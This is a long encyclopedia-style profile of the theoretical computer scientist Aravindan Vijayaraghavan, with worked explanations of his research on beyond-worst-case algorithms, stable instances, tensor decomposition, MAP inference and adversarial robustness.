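# Aravindan Vijayaraghavan: career and research in algorithms and machine learning theory

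## Career, and the question behind the research

Aravindan Vijayaraghavan is a theoretical computer scientist and an associate professor at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. He designs algorithms for machine learning, data analysis and optimization, and more recently for quantum information, and he proves guarantees on how well they work. Much of his research concerns problems that are considered intractable in theory but that practitioners solve every day. He looks for properties of real inputs that would explain the difference. His later papers deal with learning from data and labels that contain errors. One of them, written in 2024 with Hunter Lang and David Sontag, gives a theory of how a model can become more accurate than the weaker model that supplied its training labels.

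### Education and early posts

Vijayaraghavan's faculty profile, *Aravindan Vijayaraghavan* (Northwestern Engineering), lists a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and an M.A. and Ph.D. from Princeton. Moses Charikar advised his doctorate. *A Vijayaraghavan preFPO* (Lawson, 2012), which announced his pre-defence talk that March, lists Sanjeev Arora and Mark Braverman as readers and David Blei and Konstantin Makarychev as the other committee members. Makarychev was already Vijayaraghavan's co-author and later became his colleague at Northwestern.

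Vijayaraghavan's thesis, *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis in Approximation Algorithms*, appeared in September 2012. He noted that theorists had judged approximation algorithms by their worst case for decades, with many successes, but that nobody had found an algorithm with a good guarantee for several important optimization problems. He proposed studying inputs closer to those that occur in practice, and applied the idea to graph problems such as splitting a network into parts with few connections between them.

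He then spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University as a Simons Postdoctoral Research Fellow. He did a further postdoctoral year at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences while also serving as an adjunct professor at Northwestern University, according to the Simons Foundation's *Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, Ph.D*. He joined the Northwestern faculty in fall 2015, according to his home page there.

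### Worst-case analysis and the approximation factor

Any algorithm does well on some inputs and badly on others, so comparing two algorithms requires a rule for summarizing each one's performance in a single measure. Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its performance on the hardest input of a given size. When the task is to minimize some quantity, theorists usually state the result as an approximation factor, which is how many times worse than the best possible solution the algorithm's answer can be. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 2 never returns a solution whose value is more than twice the minimum.

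Suppose a district wants to open two clinics in houses along a straight road, keeping the total distance from each house to its nearest clinic as small as possible. A simple rule would be to split the road at its longest empty stretch and put a clinic in the middle house of each part. If the road runs through two compact villages ten miles apart, with ten houses in each, the rule splits the road between the villages and finds the best solution.

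If we add one farmhouse eleven miles beyond the second village, the longest empty stretch is the one before the farmhouse, so the rule gives the farmhouse its own clinic and the two villages share the other. Ignoring distances within a village, ten households then travel ten miles each, for a total of 100 miles. The best plan puts a clinic in each village, so only the farmer travels, for a total of 11 miles. The rule's total is about nine times as long. With a thousand houses in each village it is about 900 times as long, and the ratio grows without limit as the villages get larger. The rule therefore has no finite approximation factor in worst-case analysis, even though it finds the best plan when the road has only the two villages.

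The fault there is in the rule, because a computer could instead test every pair of houses. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of clinics, and the problem itself then becomes hard. Computer scientists call it k-median clustering, where k is the number of centres, here clinics. Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, a survey of the field, that almost all natural optimization problems of this kind are NP-hard. If an algorithm solved every input of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in a very large class called NP.

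Practitioners, however, do not find clustering especially difficult. Simple methods regularly return groupings of real data that look right. One possible explanation, in a phrase that Roughgarden repeats, is that "clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter". The hard inputs may look like randomly scattered points, which nobody has reason to group. People cluster images, documents or proteins because they expect groups to be there, and a clear grouping may be much easier to find than the best grouping of scattered points.

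Worst-case analysis can also lead people to choose an algorithm that is slower in practice. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. It routinely handles millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method was the first linear programming algorithm with a polynomial worst-case guarantee, but it is much slower than the simplex method in practice.

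A better analysis usually still considers the worst case, but over a narrower set of inputs. Roughgarden's example is the cache, a small fast memory that must discard a page of data whenever it is full and a new page arrives. Every deterministic rule for discarding pages has some sequence of requests on which the cache misses every time, so a plain worst-case comparison cannot separate good rules from bad ones. Albers and colleagues restricted the sequences to those that keep returning to recent pages. If every stretch of w consecutive requests touches at most about √w different pages, discarding the least recently used page leads to misses on at most 1% of requests with a cache of 10,000 pages. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee, and under some restrictions of this type, discarding the page that has been in the cache longest does strictly worse.

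The opposite danger is to assume too much. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people are friends, and then k of the people are picked at random and all made friends with one another. If k is at least a suitable constant times √(n log n), a trivial algorithm that returns the k people with the most friends will almost always find the hidden group. Roughgarden calls this algorithm useless because it depends entirely on the coin tosses. It fails if some outsiders are given a few extra friends. A useful assumption has to be weak enough to hold for real data and strong enough to make the problem easier. In his thesis, Vijayaraghavan tried to meet both demands for graph partitioning with a semi-random model, in which some choices are random and an adversary makes others.

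### The research programme at Northwestern

In 2017 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Vijayaraghavan a CAREER award, its most prestigious honour for junior faculty, worth $505,251 over five years. The project continued the argument of his thesis. Northwestern Engineering's *Aravindan Vijayaraghavan Receives NSF Honor for Young Faculty* (2017) describes its purpose as developing more general models of real-world inputs, and new techniques for clustering, graph partitioning and fitting statistical models with hidden variables. He received tenure in 2021, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern recognizes three cohorts of newly tenured faculty*.

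His research broadened over these years. In 2018 he began publishing papers with Lang and Sontag on inference in stable instances, and a series of papers with Pranjal Awasthi included work on classifiers that withstand deliberate tampering. He has also worked with Nathaniel Johnston and Benjamin Lovitz on algebraic algorithms for detecting quantum entanglement.

He set out the whole programme in "Toward a Modern Theory of Algorithms in the Machine Learning Era", a seminar he gave to his department on 10 November 2025. The abstract, in Northwestern Engineering's *Department Events & Announcements*, starts from the disconnect described above. Classification, clustering and deep learning all reduce to non-convex optimization, which resembles a search for the lowest point in a landscape with many valleys, where a method that only walks downhill may stop in the wrong one. These problems are intractable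 in the worst case, but heuristics often find good solutions in practice. Because the heuristics come without guarantees, he also asked when people can rely on the predictions of the resulting models.

The first half of the programme addresses the disconnect by proving that algorithms run in polynomial time on typical inputs. He named smoothed analysis as the framework, which measures how an algorithm performs on an adversary's input after adding small random noise. It adds noise because contrived bad cases often depend on an exact arrangement of numbers, and measured data are never exact. If a little noise destroys every bad case, an algorithm's exponential worst case is a poor predictor of its performance in practice.

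In the second half, he takes the trained model as given, as a powerful black box that may be unreliable or biased. The theorist designs an algorithm around it that measures the model's uncertainty and allows for it. Proofs in the first half assume something about the input to show that an algorithm succeeds, but proofs in the second half should assume as little as possible about the model, because nobody can yet say in general when a deep network will fail.

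The clearest example of this second half is Northwestern Engineering's *COMP_SCI 496*, a course on reliable machine learning with unreliable black-box models that Vijayaraghavan taught with Vaidehi Srinivas in spring 2026. One topic is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the user sets aside some examples with known answers, records how far the model's predictions miss on them, and uses those errors to turn each new prediction into a range. The user can make the ranges wide enough to contain the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time, however poor the model is. With a bad model, the ranges are wide and uninformative. The guarantee requires new examples to resemble the ones set aside, so the course also covers distribution shift, where they do not. Another topic is algorithms with predictions, where a conventional algorithm uses a model's forecast as a hint and is designed to limit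 the damage if the forecast is wrong.

In fall 2021 and fall 2023, he taught an earlier *COMP_SCI 496* course at Northwestern Engineering on the foundations of reliable machine learning, which dealt with incomplete, noisy or corrupted data. By 2026, his focus had moved to possible problems in the model itself.

### IDEAL

Since 2019 Vijayaraghavan has also helped run the Institute for Data, Econometrics, Algorithms, and Learning (IDEAL), an NSF-funded collaboration of Chicago-area universities. From 2019 to 2022, he and the Northwestern computer scientist Jason Hartline co-directed its first phase, which included Northwestern, the University of Chicago, and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Vijayaraghavan said in Northwestern Engineering's *New Collaborative Institute Aims to Explore Theoretical Foundations of Data Science* that data science had reached every walk of life, but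 many of its fundamental questions remained unanswered.

The two directors organized the work into "special quarters", academic terms in which several institutions offered courses and workshops on one theme. Themes included the theory of deep learning in fall 2020 and robustness in high-dimensional statistics a year later. Of the 153 students in the deep learning quarter, 81 came from outside the member universities, according to IDEAL's *The Institute for Data, Econometrics, Algorithms, and Learning*. Hartline said a quarter on data science and law in spring 2021 led to two papers at a symposium on computer science and law. Vijayaraghavan also worked on the subject, publishing with Hartline and Jinshuo Dong on protocols for classifying documents while disclosing as little of them as possible.

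In 2022 NSF awarded IDEAL $10 million for a second, five-year phase. The award merged the institute with a similar one at the University of Illinois Chicago, which leads the combined institute, and added the Illinois Institute of Technology. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Advancing the Theoretical Foundations of Data Science*, Vijayaraghavan leads the Northwestern arm, and more than 60 investigators take part, from fields including law, economics and electrical engineering.

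His titles at IDEAL have varied, mainly because of how the institute is run. Each of the five universities has a site director, and the five share responsibility for running the institute. IDEAL also planned an institute director post that would rotate every year. Avrim Blum of the Toyota Technological Institute held it first and Vijayaraghavan followed in 2023–24, with Lev Reyzin of the University of Illinois Chicago next in line. The biography for the November 2025 seminar lists Vijayaraghavan as co-director, while his own home page, as of July 2026, lists him as Northwestern site director. The two titles probably describe the same job.

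### Teaching

Vijayaraghavan has taught Northwestern's undergraduate course on the mathematical foundations of computer science eight times since 2015. Most of his other courses cover subjects he researches, including beyond worst-case analysis in spring 2017, the theory of data science in 2021 and quantum computation from 2022. In 2026 he was one of seven faculty members to receive a University Teaching Award, which recognizes undergraduate teaching. The award carries the title of Charles Deering McCormick Professor of Teaching Excellence, a three-year salary stipend and professional development funds, and its term began in the 2026–27 academic year. His academic rank remained associate professor of computer science, with a courtesy appointment in industrial engineering and management sciences.

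In Northwestern Engineering's *Bain, O’Neill, and Vijayaraghavan Honored with 2026 University Teaching Awards*, Vijayaraghavan said that his approach to teaching had changed as computer science became more interdisciplinary and more centred on data. He enjoys creating courses on new scientific advances, and students are keen to take them. He has tried to make sure that "students are exposed to foundational ideas that underlie these major developments". He added that teaching the new courses had given him a better sense of where the field is heading.

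## Algorithms for inputs that are not the worst case

Vijayaraghavan has worked with three models of realistic inputs. Semi-random models and smoothed analysis both combine an adversary with randomness, but in smoothed analysis the adversary chooses the whole input first, and the only randomness is a little noise added afterwards. The third model, perturbation stability, has no randomness. The adversary may choose any input whose best solution stays the best when the input's numbers change by up to a fixed factor. His thesis covered graph partitioning and Densest k-Subgraph, a problem on which known algorithms do about as badly on random inputs as on the worst ones.

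### Densest k-Subgraph

A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. Densest k-Subgraph is the problem of finding the k vertices with the most edges among them. It is NP-hard, and until 2010 the best algorithm had an approximation factor of roughly n^(1/3 − 1/60), where n is the number of vertices. In *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues reduced the factor to about n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, for a graph with 10,000 vertices the factor falls from about 18 to 10. If the vertices in the best group of 100 average 50 neighbours within the group, the newer algorithm finds a group that averages at least 5.

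They started from an average-case version of the problem, in which the task is to tell whether a random graph has a denser random graph hidden on k of its vertices. Whether their algorithm succeeds depends on log-density, the power to which the number of vertices must be raised to give the average number of neighbours. For example, a graph with 10,000 vertices and an average of 100 neighbours per vertex has log-density 1/2. If the hidden part has a higher log-density than the whole graph, the algorithm can detect it by counting small trees.

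At log-density 2/3, for example, a random graph on 10,000 vertices has an edge between any two vertices with probability about 0.046. Three given vertices then have about one common neighbour on average (10,000 × 0.046³), and no three have many more. Inside a hidden part with a log-density above 2/3, some three vertices have far more common neighbours, so checking every triple is enough. For other log-densities, the algorithm counts longer trees, each made of a path with single edges attached.

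The factor of n^(1/4) comes from the hardest case for this test. In a random graph with 10,000 vertices and an average of 100 neighbours per vertex, a typical group of 100 vertices has an average of one neighbour per vertex within the group. A hidden group of 100 reaches log-density 1/2 when that average is 10, so the test misses a hidden group almost ten times as dense as its surroundings, and 10 is 10,000^(1/4). No other combination of density and group size gives a larger ratio.

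The same counting also works on graphs that are not random. An adversary can build a dense group that avoids a particular small pattern, but any group with a high enough log-density must contain many copies of the right tree with the same leaves. The algorithm uses a linear program to help choose the leaves, and the trees with those leaves lead to a dense group. For any ε > 0 it achieves a factor of n^(1/4+ε) in time n^(O(1/ε)), so it slows down as the factor approaches n^(1/4). *Approximating Independent Sets Using Additive Combinatorics* (Lovett, 2026) finds large sets of vertices with no edges among them in a related way, by fixing a few vertices and checking which others become likely.

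There appears to be no published polynomial-time algorithm with a smaller exponent than 1/4. Such an algorithm would have to detect a hidden group slightly sparser than the one in the example, which Bhaskara and colleagues could do only in much more than polynomial time. As of May 2026, nobody had proved that approximating the problem within a factor of even 1.001 is NP-hard, according to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi, 2026). Under stronger assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding a large group of mutual neighbours planted in a random graph, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor. Vijayaraghavan suggested in his thesis that the problem may be about as hard on average as in the worst case, unlike graph partitioning.

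### Semi-random graph partitioning

The Balanced Cut problem is to divide a graph into two large parts with as few edges as possible between them. The best worst-case algorithms have approximation factors that grow with the size of the graph. The Unique Games Conjecture implies many limits on approximation, and results based on it and its variants suggested that efficient algorithms might not be able to achieve a constant factor.

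In *Approximation Algorithms for Semi-random Graph Partitioning Problems* (2012), Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan reasoned that people who partition a graph usually expect a good division to exist and edges between the true groups to be accidental. Their example is a wiki whose owner draws an edge between two pages whenever a visitor goes from one to the other. An edge between "Ravioli" and "Dumplings" reflects a real connection, while one between "Ravioli" and "Register Allocation" only means that a visitor switched from reading about pasta to reading about compilers.

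In their model, the adversary splits the n vertices into two equal halves. Each pair of vertices from opposite halves then gets an edge with probability ε. The adversary can add any edges within the halves and may delete some of the random edges between them. An earlier model by Feige and Kilian gave the adversary less power, because the edges within the halves were also random and the adversary could only add to them.

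If ε is greater than √(log n)·(log log n)²/n, the algorithm almost always finds a balanced cut with at most a constant times εn² edges, which is within a constant factor of the number of edges originally drawn at random between the halves. The guarantee cannot be relative to the best cut of the final graph, because if ε were 1, every possible edge between the halves would be drawn, and the adversary could delete edges to produce any graph, making the problem as hard as the worst case.

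The algorithm removes nearly all the random edges. It solves a semidefinite program, which places the vertices in space so that neighbours tend to be close together, and then cuts the long edges. It sets aside pieces that need no further splitting and repeats the process on the rest at half the length scale. Each round roughly halves the number of edges that the best solution for the remaining graph would cut. After about log log n rounds, this number is low enough for a standard worst-case algorithm to finish the job. Although that algorithm's approximation factor grows with n, it adds only a constant times the number of random edges to the total cut.

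The algorithm's cut may not be the original one, because the adversary could draw the edges within each half at random with the same probability ε, which would leave an ordinary random graph with no trace of the halves. If both halves are well connected internally and there are enough random edges, the algorithm recovers the halves almost completely. The model does not cover graphs in which the edges between groups follow a pattern. For instance, a wiki page on the chemistry of cooking would have many deliberate links to both subjects.

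### Stable instances of Max Cut

Max Cut has the opposite aim, which is to divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between them have the greatest total weight. An edge's weight might measure how different two items are. A classic algorithm by Goemans and Williamson always achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum, and the Unique Games Conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture in October 2026, so this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

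Bilu and Linial had proposed that interesting inputs are stable. If the weights are rough estimates, a best cut that changes with every small error means little. A graph is γ-stable if its best cut remains the only best cut when any of the weights are multiplied by factors between 1 and γ. Take a triangle with weights of 10 on edges AB and BC and 1 on AC. The best cut separates B from the other two vertices and has a total weight of 20. The other two cuts, which separate A or C, each have a total weight of 11. They cannot tie with the best cut unless the weight of AC rises to at least 10, so the triangle is γ-stable for every γ below 10.

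*Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the exact best cut whenever γ is at least c·√(log n)·log log n, for some constant c. The previous algorithm needed γ to be at least a constant times √n. For 10,000 vertices, ignoring constants, the requirement fell from 100 to about 7.

Their algorithm also solves a semidefinite program, which assigns each vertex an arrow of length 1 and favors opposite directions for the arrows at the two ends of a heavy edge. In general the arrows can point in many directions, but for a sufficiently stable graph they all lie along a single line, and the two directions give the two groups. If the arrows did not line up, raising some weights by a factor of at most γ would make a different cut at least as good as the original best one, which would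 contradict stability.

A graph is not stable if even one vertex fits almost equally well in both groups, so the model excludes many graphs with an otherwise obvious division. Makarychev and colleagues therefore also studied weak stability, which allows the best cut to change slightly, and found an algorithm that works for the same values of γ. With three or more groups, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best cut, however stable the graph is, unless NP = RP, which most theorists doubt.

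Stability helps much more with Minimum Multiway Cut, in which the task is to separate k given vertices from one another by removing edges of the least total weight. The 2013 algorithm required 4-stable inputs, and by the time of *Bilu-Linial stability, certified algorithms and the Independent Set problem* (2018) the requirement had fallen to 2 − 2/k. Vijayaraghavan later applied the idea of stability to image and language models.

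### Smoothed tensor decomposition

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a matrix is a two-dimensional tensor. The simplest tensors have rank one, meaning that each entry is a product of one number from each of several lists. Decomposing a tensor means writing it as a sum of as few rank-one tensors as possible. In statistics, these terms often correspond to hidden causes of the data, and the lists, or factors, describe each cause, so it is important that the decomposition is unique.

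Matrix decompositions are almost never unique. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices built from the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of two built from (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees, with one reversed. Psychologists have faced this "rotation problem" since Charles Spearman's work on mental tests in 1904. Adding a third dimension, which turns the matrix into a tensor, usually removes the problem. If we multiply three copies of each vector together instead of two, the two pairs give different tensors, with 1 in the top corner for the first pair and about 0.71 for the rotated pair.

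Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, describes an algorithm known as simultaneous diagonalization that finds the factors and also proves that they are unique. Take a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with two hidden terms. The first term has the factors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the second has (1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1). We see only the tensor, which consists of two slices:

- The first slice is 2 times the matrix from (1, 0) plus 3 times the matrix from (1, 1), which has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3).
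- The second slice is the sum of the same two matrices, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

Multiplying the first slice by the inverse of the second gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The first set of hidden factors is its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), which the matrix stretches by 2 and 3 without turning. A similar product gives the second set, and matching the amounts of stretching shows which factors belong together. Solving linear equations then gives the third factors, (2, 1) and (3, 1). In general, the algorithm uses two random mixtures of the slices. It fails if the third factors are multiples of each other, because every vector is then an eigenvector and the rotation problem returns.

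The algorithm also needs the first factors to be linearly independent of each other, and the same for the second factors. It can therefore handle at most n terms in an n × n × n tensor, but applications such as speech recognition often have many more hidden causes than measured features. In *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013) avoided this limit by using higher-order tensors. They grouped the dimensions of a five-way tensor to make an n² × n² × n tensor. Each of its long factors is a product of two original factors and has n² entries, so many more of them can be linearly independent.

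In the worst case, grouping only raises the number of terms from n to about 2n. This is because products of different vectors can add up to the same matrix, as in the two decompositions of the identity matrix, which makes them dependent. Bhaskara and colleagues let an adversary choose the factors and then added a little random noise to each. They proved that the long factors are then almost certain to be independent for up to n²/2 terms. With n = 100, that means 5,000 terms instead of about 200. With tensors of still higher order, the number can be any fixed power of n.

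They also proved that the factors are not even close to dependent, which matters because people estimate these tensors from finite samples and the estimates contain errors. The probability of failure is exponentially small in a power of n, which is important because the noise can't be redrawn if the algorithm fails.

The noise has to affect the hidden factors independently, so the theorem does not apply if, for instance, an exact law ties two causes together. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018), by Nima Anari and colleagues, extended the approach to discrete noise. In *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (2024), Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues developed methods for a broader class of random matrices, with applications to grouping data by subspace and to quantum entanglement. Bob Guo and Tanmay Sinha found an error in the first version and joined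 as authors. The corrected version recovers the main theorem but withdraws a claim about decomposing sums of powers of polynomials.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

Clustering is one of the main uses of this theory. In a mixture of Gaussians, each data point comes from one of k bell-shaped clouds, and the task is to find their centres. If the clouds are round and their width is known, we can average the products of three coordinates over the data and subtract some known terms to get a tensor whose factors are the centres. If the centres are also shifted slightly at random, tensor decomposition finds them in polynomial time, even when k is a fixed power of the dimension and the clouds overlap.

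The method does not work when many clouds share a space of few dimensions, where the centres have to be far enough apart. Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) showed in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that, for k equally common round clouds with standard deviation 1, a distance of a constant times √(log k) is enough to find the centres from a polynomial number of samples. With much less distance, a polynomial number is not always enough. The best earlier algorithm needed a distance of roughly k^(1/4) when the dimension was high. For 10,000 clouds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10, compared with 3 under the new bound.

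To prove the lower bound, they considered a large collection of mixtures and showed that for most of them, another mixture has clearly different centres but almost the same distribution of data. This happens even when the centres are random points in about log k dimensions, so adding noise to them cannot help. Their own algorithm refines rough estimates of the centres quickly, but finding those estimates takes time exponential in k. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the same distance between centres.

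Real clusters are also rarely Gaussian. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian cloud lie at about the same distance from its centre, whereas real clusters often have dense cores. In *Clustering Semi-Random Mixtures of Gaussians* (2017), Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan let an adversary move each point any distance straight towards its cluster's centre. The adversary can pull in the points on one side of a cluster and leave the rest, which shifts the cluster's average and can put points near the border in the wrong group, even though moving points inwards should only make the clusters clearer.

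They found that Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method in practice, works well despite these changes. It repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. With a suitable start and centres at least Δ standard deviations apart, where Δ is of order √(min(k, d)·log N) for N points in d dimensions, it misplaces only about kd/Δ⁴ points, up to logarithmic factors. Lloyd's algorithm tries to solve the k-means problem, and they also constructed data on which even the best solution to that problem misplaces about as many points. These results concern the grouping of the points, because the centres of the altered clusters may be far from the original ones. Tensor methods seem much less robust to such changes.

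### Checking the assumptions

People with real data usually cannot tell whether it satisfies any of these assumptions. The robust algorithm for Max Cut that Makarychev and colleagues designed addresses this problem best. It returns either the best cut or a proof that the graph is not stable enough, so anyone can run it without knowing whether the assumption holds. Earlier algorithms for stable graphs could return an inferior cut without warning.

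This safety limits which graphs an algorithm can handle. Makarychev and colleagues proved that a robust algorithm for less stable graphs would lead to a better worst-case algorithm for a version of Sparsest Cut, another partitioning problem. The Unique Games Conjecture, which has now been proved, implies that this problem has no constant-factor algorithm. Therefore, no robust polynomial-time algorithm can work for all γ-stable graphs at any fixed γ unless P = NP. The group's algorithm for weakly stable graphs, which they considered more realistic, is not robust.

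A user can also check a tensor decomposition afterward by multiplying the factors back together, comparing the result with the data and testing whether the factors are independent. If the match is exact and the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold, no other decomposition of the same rank exists. The semi-random model for graphs has no comparable test, since the adversary can make the whole graph look random. A user has to judge from how the data were produced whether the edges between groups arose by chance.

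## Learning when data, labels or models contain errors

Vijayaraghavan's work with Hunter Lang and David Sontag of MIT also began with perturbation stability. The three first published together in November 2017, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. They wanted to explain why fast approximate algorithms for labelling images do so much better than their guarantees. Two awards from NSF's Algorithms in the Field programme supported the work. Vijayaraghavan's later papers deal with errors in a classifier's inputs, in training labels and in a model's predictions.

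### Stable instances of MAP inference

In stereo vision, a computer works out how far away things are by comparing two photographs taken side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the photographs than distant ones, so the task is to label each pixel with its shift. A pixel's brightness alone is a poor guide because many other pixels look the same, so the usual model also considers neighbouring pixels. It gives each pixel a penalty for each possible label, which is low if the pixel at that shift in the other photograph looks similar. Each pair of neighbouring pixels also has a weight, which the model adds to the total penalty if their labels differ. The labelling with the lowest total is the most probable one under a statistical model called a Markov random field, and finding it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference.

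The problem is NP-hard with three or more labels, and practitioners often use one of two approximate methods. The first is a linear program that can divide a pixel among several labels, such as half "near" and half "far". This makes the problem easy to solve, but the solution may not give each pixel a single label. The second, alpha-expansion, starts from any labelling and considers one label at a time. It finds the best set of pixels to switch to that label and stops when no such switch lowers the cost.

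Both methods have an approximation factor of 2 (after rounding, for the linear program), but this guarantees very little. For one stereo image, *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) shows a labelling within that factor that agrees with the best one on fewer than 1% of pixels. The linear program's actual answer agreed with the best one on more than 99%.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2017) had already proved, in *Optimality of Approximate Inference Algorithms on Stable Instances*, that both methods are exact on sufficiently stable inputs. The linear program finds the best labelling if that labelling remains uniquely best when any of the weights fall by up to half, and alpha-expansion finds it if it remains uniquely best when any of the weights rise to as much as double. Both conditions keep the pixels' own costs fixed.

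A method can fail even when the other method's condition holds. Suppose three pixels are all neighbours, with a penalty of 5 for each pair whose labels differ. The first pixel can have label 2 or 3 without penalty, the second 1 or 2, and the third 1 or 3. The only other option is label 3 for the second pixel, with a penalty of 8. The best labelling gives all three pixels label 3, for a total penalty of 8, because in any other labelling at least two pairs differ, which adds at least 10. The linear program divides each pixel equally between its two penalty-free labels. Any two pixels then have half their labelling in common, so each pair adds 2.5 and the total is only 7.5.

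If we halve the weights in this example, a labelling with two differing pairs has an objective value of 5, lower than that of the original best labelling, so the linear program's condition does not hold. Raising the weights never changes the best labelling, so alpha-expansion still finds it. The general proof for the linear program resembles the one for Max Cut. If the linear program's answer splits any pixel between labels, halving the weights between pixels with the same label makes some other labelling at least as good as the best one.

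As with Max Cut, full stability is a very strict condition, and Lang and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that real images rarely, if ever, satisfy it. But when they changed the weights for one stereo image, more than 95% of the labels stayed the same. They therefore divided images into blocks and proved that the linear program is exact on every block that is stable both by itself and under certain changes to the costs of its border pixels. These changes represent the influence of the rest of the image.

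They found large stable blocks in three stereo images and in three segmentation images, where the labels are objects instead of shifts. The largest blocks tended to coincide with real objects. A smaller share of the stereo images was stable than of the segmentation images, possibly because the test is slow and they had to shrink the stereo images to run it. Only the larger blocks count as evidence, since almost any single pixel that the linear program labels correctly forms a stable block.

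Lang, Reddy and colleagues (2021) themselves pointed out another weakness of block stability in *Beyond Perturbation Stability*. The changes a block must withstand come from the linear program's solution, so the theory does not explain when or why real images would have stable blocks. They proposed instead that a real image is a stable instance with some errors in its costs and weights.

Suppose the hidden instance stays stable even if the pixels' costs also rise by up to 1. Then any labelling whose total cost is within 50 of the minimum has at most 50 wrong pixels. Small errors change the total cost of every labelling only slightly. The linear program's solution for the observed image is therefore close to the minimum cost for the hidden instance, so nearly all its labels are right. Lang and colleagues also relaxed the definition of stability, so that the best labelling only has to be better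 than those that alpha-expansion could reach from it in one move.

They tested the idea by searching for the nearest stable instance with the same best labelling as each of three stereo images:

| Image | Pixel costs changed | Weights changed | Proven limit on wrong labels | Actual wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 0.27% |
| Venus | 22.5% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.16% |
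| Cones | 1.2% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 0.22% |

The limits are 13 to 20 times the actual errors, and calculating them requires both the best labelling and the linear program's solution. Venus needed changes to more than a fifth of its pixel costs, so calling it nearly stable is a stretch.

*Graph cuts always find a global optimum for Potts models* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2020) shows a result about alpha-expansion that needs no assumption about the image. The labelling the method stops at is always the best one for a slightly different instance, in which the weight between any two neighbours it gives the same label is doubled. The method therefore does well if the best labellings of all such instances are close to the best labelling of the original.

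They calculated how far apart these labellings could be for six images. On a segmentation image of a car, every labelling that alpha-expansion could return agrees with the best one on at least 91.9% of pixels. They also found one that agrees on only 92.6%, so the 91.9% limit is nearly exact. On three stereo images, the guaranteed agreement was only 62% to 71%. Yet on one of these, alpha-expansion agreed with the best labelling on over 99% of pixels and took less than ten seconds, while an exact solver took more than four hours. The theory explains much less of the method's success on stereo images than on segmentation.

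### Adversarial robustness

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. A classifier is adversarially robust at an input if it gives every nearby input the same label as the original. "Nearby" often means that each coordinate, such as the brightness of a pixel, differs from the original by at most some amount δ.

Many classifiers compute a score and use its sign as the label. Checking whether an adversary can flip a positive label is therefore an optimization problem, which is to find the lowest score among nearby inputs. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied classifiers whose score is a polynomial. The problem is easy when the polynomial is linear. Suppose the score is 3x − 2y + z and equals 4 at some input. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to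 δ does best by lowering x and z by δ and raising y by δ. This reduces the score by 6δ, so the label is safe as long as δ is below 2/3.

If the score also contains products of two coordinates, the best change to one coordinate depends on the others and the problem becomes NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm solves a semidefinite program and randomly rounds the solution. It either proves that no change of up to δ flips the label, or finds a change that flips it but may be larger than δ by a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. For 1,000 coordinates, the factor is about 2.6, ignoring constants.

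The algorithm can also help train robust classifiers by finding inputs on which the current candidate fails. If some linear classifier makes no errors under changes of up to δ, the training method finds one in polynomial time that makes very few errors under the same changes. For quadratic classifiers, the guarantee covers only changes that are smaller by a factor of √(log n). Awasthi and colleagues proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, any polynomial-time method for quadratic classifiers must lose at least some power of log n in the size of the changes it can handle. Without the robustness requirement, quadratic classifiers are learnable in polynomial time. All these results assume that a perfectly robust classifier of the right type exists, and people with real data seldom know whether one does.

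Vijayaraghavan and his co-authors also looked for representations of data that small changes to the data cannot affect much. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto a low-dimensional subspace that preserves as much of the data as possible, but some subspaces are much more sensitive to small changes than others. Suppose we project points with 10,000 coordinates onto a line. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 moves the projection by only 0.01 if the line runs along one of the axes, but can move it by 1 if the line is at the same angle to every axis, because the changes can add up.

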